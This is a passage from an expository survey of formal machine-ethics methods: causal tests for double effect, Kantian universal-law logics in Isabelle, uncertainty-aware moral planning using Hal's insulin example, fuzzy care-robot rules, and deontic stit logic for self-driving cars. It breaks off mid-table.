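But-for causation fails more seriously when two events would each have been enough to produce a harm. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, give the example of a village that draws its water from a lake. Two factories, one making connected speakers and the other life-saving medicines, start production at the same time. The plant that normally treats the medicine factory's wastewater is broken. The waste from either factory would be enough to make the water untreatable, and the villagers lose their supply.

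If the speaker factory had not started, they would have lost it anyway, and the same is true of the medicine factory. So neither factory is a but-for cause of the harm, and no one counts as responsible for it.

This can reverse a verdict on double effect. Suppose the speaker factory's jobs are worth 1, its managers intend only the jobs, and the loss of water is worth −10. If the speaker factory pollutes alone, HERA's original balance is −9 and production is forbidden. If the medicine factory pollutes too, the loss of water is no longer a consequence of making speakers, so the balance is 1 and production is permissible. The newer balance avoids this by counting everything that is true, whether or not the action caused it, but it would therefore also forbid unrelated acts, such as someone in another town posting a letter on the day the village lost its water.

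Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalise a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the result. Here, one such set contains the speaker factory's wastewater, and another contains the medicine factory's wastewater and the broken treatment plant, so starting either factory is a cause of the harm. Holding each factory responsible for the full loss would forbid making the speakers whether or not the medicine factory was running.

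Timing also affects which factories are causes. If the medicine factory starts a few hours later, the lake is already over the limit when the factory's waste arrives, so the waste changes nothing about the water and only the speaker factory is a cause.

The implementation is an answer set program that works through the history of events. An event directly causes a fact if it made that fact true and the fact has stayed true since. If the fact then triggers another event, the program traces the chain back, from the missing water to the failure of the waterworks, the discharge and finally the decisions to start production. The program tracks the causes of each simple fact separately. In another example, any of three parallel switches can complete a circuit that electrocutes a person. Somebody closes switch 1, but it is opened again before the power comes on. Switches 2 and 3 are closed when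 the power comes on. The program lists those who closed switches 2 and 3 and turned on the power, but not whoever closed switch 1.

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that this program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives that an event is a cause exactly when the event meets their definition. The theorem assumes that conditions are written in a standard form without redundant alternatives. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the causal part, but it does not show that Wright's test captures what people mean by a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues argue for that with cases like the lake.

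The program continues work by Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had already used answer set programming to formalise double effect and several other principles. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that Berreby and her colleagues deliberately avoided counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Their framework can compare the verdicts of different principles on the same events, but Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) observe in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* that it gives no final decision when the principles disagree.

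Sarmiento and colleagues also object to two common shortcuts. Some programs list a person's death as a built-in effect of pulling the trolley lever, which makes pulling it look like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the act and attribute every difference to the agent, so the person at the lever would be blamed if a hitman shot someone on the track in the meantime. They think a program should list only the trolley's movement as the lever's effect and work out the consequences from there.

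But-for causation still has the advantage of covering prevention. The good effect of switching the trolley is that five deaths do *not* happen. In HERA, the switch counts as a cause of this effect, because without it the five would die. In the 2022 program, the five are alive at the start and stay alive, so the cause of their being alive comes before the story begins. Double effect requires identifying both who killed the one person and who saved the five, and the program can currently identify only the killer. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a relation of prevention.

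### What people approve when they approve a model

In the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis presents the smart home example after asking what is left to prove if stakeholders can sign off the rules and utilities. A resident who checked every line of the house's model would have no reason to object, because each line looks reasonable and the refusal comes from combining the lines with the five conditions.

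Technical expertise is not enough either. Dennis and Fisher admit that they did not fully understand their own reasoner's conditions. Their published account of the failure omits the faulty intentions, which stop the house, as printed, from evacuating even by day. Working through a daytime fire by hand would have revealed this error.

It would make more sense to ask people to approve verdicts. The house has four options, and a fire and daylight can each be present or absent, so there are only sixteen cases to show them. Larger models have too many cases to list, and there a model checker can test a general requirement instead. For Juno, Dennis and colleagues used this one:

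$$\Box(B(\textit{fire}) \Rightarrow \Diamond D(\textit{evacuate}))$$

It means that whenever the house believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. They proved this for a utilitarian agent and for the Kantian one, but report no proof for double effect. Such checks have to be repeated because residents may change their utilities after moving in. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could retest itself against standard scenarios and warn the users when a new preference causes problems.

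The requirement needs the same scrutiny as the model, because $D$ records only that the house attempted an evacuation. Under the printed mechanisms, a house that ordered everyone out at night and left the lights off would satisfy the formula, even though nobody could find the door.

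## Kant's universal law as a logic

While double effect judges an act by its causes and aims, Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law tests the principle behind the act, which Kant called a maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* describes a maxim as a statement that one will do an act A in circumstances C for the sake of a purpose E. The formula permits people to act only on maxims that they can, at the same time, will as a law for everyone.

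Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a false promise to repay. If everyone in need did this, lenders would not believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. The universal law formula therefore concerns many agents even when only one is acting. Applying it requires working out what would follow if everyone shared the maxim, not predicting what others will do.

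### What kind of contradiction

Kant wrote that a bad maxim leads to a contradiction once it is a universal law, but philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three readings. On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible. For example, nobody could make a false promise, because promises would no longer exist. This reading fails for violence, because killing would still be possible even if every tired mother killed children who cried at night. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose or a harmony of purposes, but the agent may not care about either. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which the act would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose.

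### Olson's logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns the practical reading into the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It has three sorts of things, namely objects, agents and actions, and these main expressions:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\textit{Does}(a,b)$ | Agent $a$ does action $b$ |
| $\textit{Causes}(\varphi_1,\varphi_2)$ | Doing or omitting an action causes $\varphi_2$ |
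| $\textit{Wills}(a,\varphi)$ | Agent $a$ is committed to making $\varphi$ true |
| $\textit{For}(\varphi_1,\varphi_2)$ | The maxim of doing $\varphi_1$ for the purpose $\varphi_2$ |
| $\textit{Perm}$, $\textit{Imp}$, $\textit{Obl}$ | A maxim is permissible, impermissible or obligatory |

The verdicts apply to maxims, so cutting someone with a knife can be impermissible for a murderer and permissible for a surgeon. Four rules matter most in the proofs:

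- Consistency: an agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- Entailment: an agent who wills something wills everything that follows from it.
- Means: if an agent acts on a maxim, the act causes the purpose.
- Life: an agent who wills anything is alive.

The entailment rule removes the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it, on which double effect depends.

Olson's example is Karli, who considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel:

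$$M = \textit{For}(\textit{Does}(\textit{karli}, \textit{falsePromise}(\textit{jan})),\ \textit{HasTravelMoney}(\textit{karli}))$$

To universalize a maxim, Olson replaces its names with variables. The agent and any names in the purpose become "every", and names that appear only in the act become "some". Karli's maxim becomes a law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone:

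$$UL(M) = \forall a_1\,(\textit{Wills}(a_1, \textit{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\,\textit{Does}(a_1, \textit{falsePromise}(a_2)))$$

Let $\Gamma$ be the facts about the agent's world. A maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction ($\bot$) follows from these facts and the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal law:

$$\textit{Perm}(M) \iff \Gamma,\ \textit{Wills}(a, UL(M)) \land \textit{Wills}(a, M) \nvdash \bot$$

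A prover shows that a maxim is impermissible by finding a contradiction. Showing that a maxim is permissible is harder, because first-order logic is only semi-decidable. Olson's three worked proofs, all done on paper, establish prohibitions.

### Karli's false promise, line by line

The proof needs three facts, none of them moral:

- F1: somebody else wills to have travel money.
- F2: a promise to repay brings money only if the lender believes it.
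- F3: lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By F1 and the entailment rule, she wills that somebody makes a false promise.
2. By F3, she wills that no lender believes promises to repay.
3. By F2, she wills that such promises do not bring money. A false promise is a kind of promise, so she wills that her own promise to Jan does not bring her money.
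4. By the consistency rule, she does not will that it does.
5. Karli also wills her maxim. By the means and entailment rules, she wills that her promise to Jan brings her money.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The verdict is right, but the universal law isn't needed to reach it. Karli's maxim already contains a false promise, so line 2 follows from the maxim and F3 alone. F3 is far too strong, since it implies that a single lie destroys all trust. If anyone in Karli's world had ever made a false promise, the same reasoning would forbid her to borrow money honestly.

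Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most". A simpler fix would be to assume that lenders believe promises only if at least one person who wants travel money doesn't lie to get it. Karli's lie is consistent with this assumption as long as somebody else stays honest, but the universal law is not. The contradiction would then come from universalizing.

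### Murder for a job, and never helping

The other two cases also end in prohibitions.

| Maxim | Facts needed | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely | Someone wants to be hired over Karli; murder brings a secure job only if nobody murders the murderer | Murder is and is not a means to the job |
| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without help from someone | Karli is alive and is not alive |

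Maxims of false promising and murder would defeat their own purposes if everyone acted on them. Kantians say that such maxims break perfect duties, which allow no exceptions. A maxim of never helping others would instead defeat something that any will requires, so it breaks an imperfect duty. Karli must therefore help some people sometimes.

The murder proof depends on the word "securely", which comes from Korsgaard. She admits that the practical reading has trouble with killing for revenge, where the killer wants only the immediate result. In Olson's logic, Karli's revenge would still work if everyone took revenge. The life rule could produce a contradiction, but only if somebody wanted revenge on Karli, and even then she would have only an imperfect duty to refrain from such murders sometimes.

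The duty to help also takes an odd form. Olson defines a maxim as obligatory if omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible, so Karli's obligation is to help someone *in order to have leisure*. If helping takes up her time instead, this maxim is also impermissible under the means rule.

### Earlier work in proof assistants

Thomas Powers sketched several ways to mechanize the formula but built none of them. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that other researchers then expressed the categorical imperative, and Constant's objection to it, in answer set programming. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, still called the first formula an open problem. They instead used HERA to automate the second formula, under which anyone an act treats as a means must also benefit from its goal. A bystander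 may switch the runaway trolley if only those who help bring about the goal count as means, but not if everyone the act directly affects counts, because the person on the side track gains nothing.

Much of the later work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. Higher-order logic is expressive enough to define other logics inside it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes LogiKEy, a workbench that defines logics this way. It has one layer for logics, one for moral or legal theories and one for applications. A user can change the logic and run the same example again with existing provers and model finders.

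A data-protection example from Benzmüller and colleagues shows why the choice of logic matters. A company must process personal data lawfully, keep data that it has processed lawfully, and erase data that it has processed unlawfully. It then processes Peter's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the software proved that the company must both erase the data and not erase it. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also proved an obligation to kill a person called Mary. They switched to a logic with conditional obligations, written $O(\textit{erase} \mid \textit{unlawful})$, which avoided both problems.

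In a larger case, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Isabelle to check the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every purposive agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The provers helped them repair minor gaps in the argument. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses LogiKEy to check ethical arguments that language models translated into logic.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the formula of universal law to one of these conditional logics in about 100 lines. Her maxims include circumstances, an act and a goal. A maxim is prohibited if it would stop being effective once everyone willed it. She proved in Isabelle that lying is prohibited, because the liar's goal requires being believed, and that joking is permissible, because the joker's goal does not. She also proved that a householder may lie to a murderer who conceals his purpose,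 whereas the judgement process of Cointe and colleagues ruled out lying to Constant's murderer.

These proofs are weaker than they look. The printed proof about lying never uses the premise that the maxim is a lie, or the premise that universal lying destroys trust. It relies on a condition that maxims be "well formed", meant to exclude ones like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast". The condition is:

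$$\forall w\,(\neg(C \rightarrow G) \land \neg(C \rightarrow A(s)))$$

An "if-then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So in every possible world $w$, the circumstances of a well-formed maxim hold, but agent $s$ never does the act and never reaches the goal. Since nobody acts on such a maxim, it is trivially true that *if* everyone did, it would be ineffective. The axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about joking. Isabelle probably accepted the proof about joking because the proof's premises contradict one another.

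Singh also ran eight tests. Her system passed all of them, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two. None of the tests checks whether the system permits a harmless act. She seems to have meant only that the circumstances don't *guarantee* the act or the goal, which would be written $\neg\forall w\,(C \rightarrow G) \land \neg\forall w\,(C \rightarrow A(s))$, but she would need to prove the results again with this condition.

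*Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (Diekmann, 2023) uses a personal interpretation of the categorical imperative to teach modelling in Isabelle.

### Maxims that are too narrow, and harmless ones that fail

Critics have long objected that people can pass Kant's test by describing their maxims narrowly. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie, and trust would survive. She accepts this as a limitation of her system.

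Olson guards against it by leaving circumstances out of maxims and replacing names with variables, so a promise to Jan becomes a promise to somebody. But his procedure doesn't change the predicates that describe acts and purposes. Suppose Karli wants money for a trip to Iceland. If a programmer writes the purpose as $\textit{HasMoneyFor}(\textit{karli}, \textit{iceland})$, the universal law covers every traveller and destination, but if the programmer writes $\textit{HasIcelandMoney}(\textit{karli})$, it covers only people who want to go to Iceland. If nobody else wants to go, other borrowers can stay honest, and Karli's lie passes the test with F3 repaired as above.

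The same choice affects harmless maxims. A standard example is playing tennis at ten on Sunday because the courts are empty then. There is nothing wrong with this plan, but the courts would be full if everyone followed it. In Olson's logic, if the hour appears as a name, the universal law is only that everyone who wants an empty court plays at *some* time, and the maxim passes. If the hour is part of the action's description, everyone plays at ten and the maxim fails. The logic constrains maxims a little, but the verdict can depend on notation.

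Pomona College's *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023) summarizes the philosopher Henry Allison's reply that maxims are general policies, so plans about one lender or one hour are not maxims. But as a student in the course pointed out, people who break a rule often think "just this once". *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) instead proposes rewording harmless maxims, for example by adding conditions, though Olson's maxims have no separate place for conditions.

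Charity is another difficult case because if everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor people left to help. Korsgaard answers that this fulfils the helper's purpose, so no contradiction arises. Olson, however, looks for a contradiction in whether the *agent's own act* causes the purpose to be fulfilled. Suppose Karli gives Jan money to lift her out of poverty, someone else wants the same for Jan, and a gift has this effect only if nobody else gives. Under the universal law, both give, so Karli's gift no longer causes Jan's escape from poverty, and her generosity is impermissible by Olson's test.

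Some harmless maxims fail even without being universalized. If the background facts state that tea doesn't cure colds, drinking it as a cure violates the means rule and so counts as impermissible, though it is merely foolish. A worse problem is that the logic makes no reference to time. As Olson applies the entailment rule, an agent who wills anything also wills every fact in $\Gamma$. If one of those facts is that Karli has no travel money, she wills that she has none, so any maxim for getting some, even through honest work, produces a contradiction. Attaching times to the facts and purposes would remove this problem.

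### Facts in place of moral intuitions

Olson presents the logic as a way to judge maxims without writing moral intuitions into the machine. It succeeds in one sense, because it has no premise that lying or murder is wrong, and the surgeon needs no exception from a rule against harm.

But the verdicts depend on which facts someone supplies. Without the facts about lenders and trust, no contradiction follows and Karli may lie, so an agent that lacks such facts will permit more. A designer also has to judge whether the facts are good enough. F3 yields the expected verdict on Karli's lie but also condemns honest borrowers. The designer would notice the problem only on seeing that second verdict, and would need some moral judgment to recognize it as wrong.

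The verdict also depends on moral judgment about how to describe the act. Olson concedes that the logic might permit Karli's murder of Jan if it were described as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true. He takes maxims as given and accepts that describing them properly probably requires moral intuition. Two robots could describe the same killing in these two ways and reach opposite verdicts, and the logic has no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

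## Planning when outcomes and moral theories are uncertain

In Olson's logic, an act either causes its purpose or doesn't, and the mechanisms in HERA are also deterministic. Ethan's planner lists the concerns a plan might violate, but not how likely each violation is. Most of these programs also apply a single theory or ranking. Real agents seldom know exactly what their acts will lead to, and the people affected may disagree about which theory is right.

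The standard way to handle uncertain outcomes is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, objects that this treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people as no worse than killing one person for certain, and that it ignores who bears the risk and who benefits. People also rarely stand by such calculations after an accident. Companies apologise or blame someone else, but they seldom say that the deaths were an acceptable part of a policy with the best average result.

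### Defending a choice from every outcome

Hansson's alternative is hypothetical retrospection. Before deciding, the agent imagines each possible outcome and asks, looking back from it, whether the decision was right given what the agent knew when deciding. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm and never has a fire can still defend the purchase. Hypothetical retrospection is different from avoiding regret, because someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms even though the decision was sound.

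The agent should look for the outcomes in which each option would be hardest to defend, and choose an option that is acceptable when judged from all of them. If no option is, Hansson recommends the one whose worst case is least unacceptable.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner based on this idea. Its model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Instead of the usual single reward function, the model has several moral theories, each of which evaluates events in its own terms. A utilitarian theory assigns numbers to events and averages them, weighted by probability. An absolute rule against theft records only whether a theft occurs, and any plan with some chance of theft violates it. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories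 or leave them equal.

An outcome $h$ of a plan is indefensible under a theory if some other plan meets two conditions:

1. It has a possible outcome that the theory considers better than $h$.
2. The theory already favoured that plan when the agent made the decision.

The objection lapses if a higher-ranked theory favours the plan the agent chose. A plan's non-acceptability, $N$, is the total probability of its indefensible outcomes, and an outcome that two theories condemn counts twice. The planner picks the plan with the lowest $N$. (The printed formula counts every single objection, but the published results fit one count per theory.)

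### May Hal steal Carla's insulin?

Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will get more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house. In each hour that he waits, he dies with probability 0.6. Each death has a utility of −10.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 | No |
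| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 | No |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 | Yes |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 | −20 | Yes |

The planner works as follows:

1. It starts from the first state and adds the states that each action could lead to, with a rough estimate of their worth under each theory.
2. It works backwards from the latest states to replace these estimates with calculated values. Stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, and waiting throughout has −8.4. Waiting for an hour and then stealing has $0.6 \times (-10) + 0.4 \times (-5) = -8$.
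3. It discards a plan if another is better under one theory and at least as good under the rest. Waiting and then stealing drops out here, because stealing at once has a higher utility and both plans involve theft.
4. It repeats these steps until the remaining plans lead to no unexplored states and the values settle.
5. It lists every course of events that each remaining plan allows, with its probability.
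6. It compares these outcomes across plans and selects the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

Suppose the two theories, utility and no stealing, have equal rank. If Hal waits and dies, his choice is wrong under utility, because stealing had better prospects and could have saved him. This gives waiting an $N$ of 0.84. Stealing is wrong under the no-stealing theory whatever the outcome, so its $N$ is 1. The planner therefore selects waiting.

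Kolker and colleagues print these two figures. The same definitions give the results for other choices of theory:

| Theories | $N$ for waiting | $N$ for stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| No stealing only | 0 | 1 | Wait |
| Both, equal rank | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |
| Both, utility first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Both, no stealing first | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Equal rank doesn't give the theories equal influence. Since stealing always scores 1, Hal would have to wait even if waiting had a 99% chance of killing him.

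### A longer wait

Kolker and colleagues extended the case to twenty ten-minute steps for their experiments. Without insulin, Hal now has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step, and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal may get caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for her. Hal's life and Carla's life are now separate moral theories.

| Theories | Plan chosen | $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | 0.109 |
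| Carla above Hal | Wait | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing, all equal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing without compensation | Steal and leave a large sum | 0.147 |

(The original ranks Carla below Hal in the last row, but 0.147 fits equal ranks.)

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes where Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. This can't be right under their own definition, because no other plan offered Hal better prospects. The figure is much closer to Carla's risk of dying, about 11 percent.

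Adding the rule against theft raises $N$ by 0.128, the chance that Hal avoids being caught and survives two steps ($0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4$). Hal usually dies before he can steal anything, so he rarely breaks the rule. Waiting would score almost 1 because it is almost certain to kill him. The planner therefore now recommends stealing, although it recommended waiting in the two-hour version with the same rule at equal rank.

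It also has the perverse result that the planner permits a theft that will probably fail to save Hal but forbids one that would probably succeed. Suppose Hal were certain to reach the insulin in time. Every outcome of stealing would then involve theft, so stealing would score at least 1. Waiting would score very slightly less, because Hal has a minute chance of surviving all twenty steps, so the planner would choose waiting.

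### How far this differs from expected value

With a single utilitarian theory, the planner maximises expected utility. The plan with the highest expected utility has no indefensible outcomes, since no other plan had better prospects. Any plan with a lower expected utility has at least one indefensible outcome, because its worst outcome must be worse than the best outcome of the highest-utility plan. Hansson's objection about the 1,000 deaths therefore applies to this version too.

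The procedure makes a difference only when there are several theories. Its main advantage is that the theories need no common scale, so nobody has to decide how many thefts are as bad as a death. But non-acceptability measures only how likely an indefensible outcome is, not how bad it is. In the two-hour version, 0.6 of the score for stealing comes from outcomes in which both people live and the only complaint is the theft, yet these count as heavily as Hal's death. Hansson's own fallback does account for how serious the worst case is, but it requires comparing the seriousness of different wrongs, which the planner was designed to avoid.

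Hansson accepts expected value for some decisions. If the aim is to reduce road deaths, and compulsory seat belts would cut them from 400 to 300 a year, the averages are a good guide because there are so many accidents. But Hal's decision happens only once, and it puts Carla at risk for Hal's benefit. Hansson thinks people have a right, though not an absolute one, not to be put at risk by others. He would allow such risks if they are part of a system that benefits the person exposed, as when drivers endanger one another but all get to drive.

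### Degrees of risk as rules

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) address a different kind of uncertainty in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. If "the illness is severe" is true to degree 0.9, this means that "severe" describes the illness well, not that there is a 90 percent chance of severe illness.

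In their case study, a competent adult refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, and converts each rating into degrees of three categories. Rules then determine the risk of physical harm:

| Severity | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
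| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Each rule also has a certainty factor, which is a measure of its author's confidence in the rule. A conclusion's degree of truth is that of the rule's least true condition multiplied by this factor. For example, if severity is high to degree 0.9, mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, and the rule's certainty factor is 0.9, then the risk is high to degree $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

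To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi split them into twelve simple ones and drew them as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions through rules to conclusions. They traced which conclusions the tokens could reach, checked for missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules, and found none. But the rules include no count of refusals, so a competent patient with a severe illness could be asked the same thing indefinitely.

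To validate the rules, they compared them with a reference model that is meant to come from medical experts. The reference model included a rule that the robot lacked and a factor that its rules didn't consider, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. They added both and ran two tests. The first test required the high risk in the example above to exceed 0.7, and it passed with 0.72.

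The second test concerned a patient with a moderate illness, a good mental condition and moderate long-term consequences. "Try again later" had to exceed 0.7 but reached only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors. Their calculation leaves out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, and including it would reduce the result to about 0.51. No patient could pass this test, because the conclusion depends on two rules in a row with factors of 0.8. Even if every condition were completely true, it could reach only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Either the factors or the threshold must change.

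Unlike an expected-value calculation, these rules contain no probabilities of outcomes and no values for health or autonomy. A nurse could read the table and object to a particular entry, but couldn't see how health was traded off against autonomy, because the table doesn't show why a certain level of risk justifies asking again.

### Computing time, probabilities and weights

The larger insulin problem has 286 combinations of state and time, and Kolker and colleagues solved each variant without costs in under 60 milliseconds on a laptop. But the planner has to compare the courses of events that could follow from different plans, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of a plan. With two possible results per step, a twenty-step plan has about a million possible courses of events. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.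 They also added a budget for ordinary costs so that an investment agent, for example, can't bankrupt its owner by giving to charity.

The planner takes its probabilities as given, and small changes in the inputs can reverse its advice. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version for single decisions that has the same problem. A university library could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to someone with a test the next day. This would raise the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the others find out. If passing is worth 1, the program recommends the book as long as the harm of being found out is below 4.8, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify setting that harm at 4 rather than 5.

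The program also accepts words in place of exact probabilities, and "probable" covers anything from 63 to 87 percent. Suppose the harm is 5 and a student who uses the book will "probably" pass. The program should recommend the book only if the chance of passing is above about 72 percent. "Probably" could mean a chance above or below that, so the word alone doesn't determine the recommendation.

The theories also need weights. Kolker and colleagues leave it to owners, regulators or the people affected to choose and rank the theories. A ranking can give one theory absolute priority or treat two as equal, but it can't show that someone is twice as confident in one as in the other. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a method that instead gives each theory a credence, a number that represents confidence in it, with all the credences adding up to 1. The program multiplies each theory's score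 for an act by that theory's credence and sums the results.

This brings back the need for a common scale, and a theory with very low credence can dominate the decision. In the two-hour version, stealing yields 3.4 more units of utility than waiting. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and the rule against theft has a credence of 0.01 but gives theft a score of −1,000. Weighted by credence, stealing gains about 3.4 under utilitarianism and loses 10 under the rule, so Hal must wait.

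Both methods still require a moral decision about how to combine the theories. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) makes the same point about collecting people's opinions, where somebody has to decide whose views count and how to measure and combine them. The values themselves also need a moral justification. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward has little to do with acting morally unless the reward is itself moral.

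## Obligations of self-driving cars among other road users

Kolker and colleagues' planner needs a probability for everything that might happen, including what other people do. A car joining a motorway seldom has a reliable probability for what the driver in the next lane will do. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) instead derive a car's duties from what its own choices guarantee, whatever other drivers do. They build on the same logic by John Horty that Bringsjord and colleagues used for the two hospital robots.

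### Rules that a car can break

An engineer might write "the car always keeps its distance" as $\Box\,\textit{distance}$. This formula is false if the car gets too close even once, and assuming it together with such a lapse gives a contradiction, from which anything follows. The obligation $O\,\textit{distance}$ can still hold when the car violates it, so the engineer can ask what the car ought to do next.

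A duty that arises only when someone has broken another duty is a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act, under which providers must correct or withdraw a system that doesn't conform. Standard deontic logic copes badly with such duties. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, discusses a well-known example about holiday cottages:

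1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. There is a fence.

In standard deontic logic, the second and third statements imply that there ought to be a white fence. A white fence is a fence, and anything that follows from an obligatory state is also obligatory, so there ought to be a fence. This contradicts the first statement, although most people see no conflict between the statements.

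### Choices in a branching future

Horty's logic uses "sees to it that" (stit) models, which represent time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment, and each complete path is a history. An agent's choice at a moment narrows the set of possible histories without selecting a single one, and other agents' choices and chance narrow it further. The agents choose independently, so any choice by one is compatible with any choice by another.

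An agent $\alpha$ sees to it that $A$, written $[\alpha\,\textit{cstit}: A]$, if $A$ is true in every history its choice leaves open. A stricter operator, *dstit*, also requires that $A$ was avoidable. If a car slides on ice into another lane and could do nothing else, it has changed lanes but has not seen to it, in the stricter sense, that it changed lanes.

Dominance act utilitarianism adds a value for each history, which all the agents share. To compare two choices, one holds fixed what the others do. Choice $K'$ is at least as good as $K$ if, for each combination of the others' choices, no history under $K$ is worth more than any history under $K'$. If the reverse is not also true, $K'$ dominates $K$. An agent ought to see to it that $A$ if every undominated choice guarantees $A$:

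$$\odot[\alpha\,\textit{cstit}: A] \iff K \subseteq |A| \text{ for every undominated } K$$

Here $|A|$ is the set of histories in which $A$ is true. A conditional obligation ranks the choices using only the histories in which the condition holds.

This resolves the fence paradox. Shea-Blymyer assigns a value of 9 to histories with no fence, 8 to those with a white fence and 7 to those with a fence of another colour. The owner therefore ought to have no fence, but if there is one, it ought to be white, because that is the best of the histories with a fence. Both duties hold even if the owner puts up a fence.

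The paradox returns if a fence is unavoidable. Every choice then guarantees a fence, so the duty to have none disappears, even though a person could still think the fence breaks the rules. Shea-Blymyer considers a mechanism for releasing agents from duties they cannot meet, but notes the objection that nobody could then tell a broken norm from permission to ignore it.

Duties can also disappear after a failure. If a car ought to be in the exit lane at the next moment and makes an undominated choice, it still has that duty when the moment comes. If it makes a worse choice, the duty may lapse even though the car could still fulfil it, because another choice may now be best. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that a missed duty persists in some models, but only where the best choices after the failure still guarantee what the car originally had to do.

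### Two cars at a merge

Suppose car A wants to join a motorway and car B is already in the lane. The shared values are:

| Car A | B makes room | B keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merges smoothly | 10 | 0 (crash) |
| Swerves in | 7 | 0 (crash) |
| Waits | 5 | 6 |

Merging smoothly dominates swerving, since it is better if B makes room and no worse if B doesn't. Neither merging smoothly nor waiting dominates the other, so A has two undominated choices. Both rule out swerving, so A ought not to swerve. But A has no duty to avoid a crash, because merging smoothly might end in one.

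B has no duty to make room either. Making room is better if A merges or swerves, but worse by one point if A waits. If both outcomes of A waiting were worth 5, making room would dominate and B would have to do it. A still couldn't count on B making room, because the comparison of A's options would include the case in which B breaks its duty.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal by Intel's Mobileye division for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. They formalised four of its six rules:

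| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
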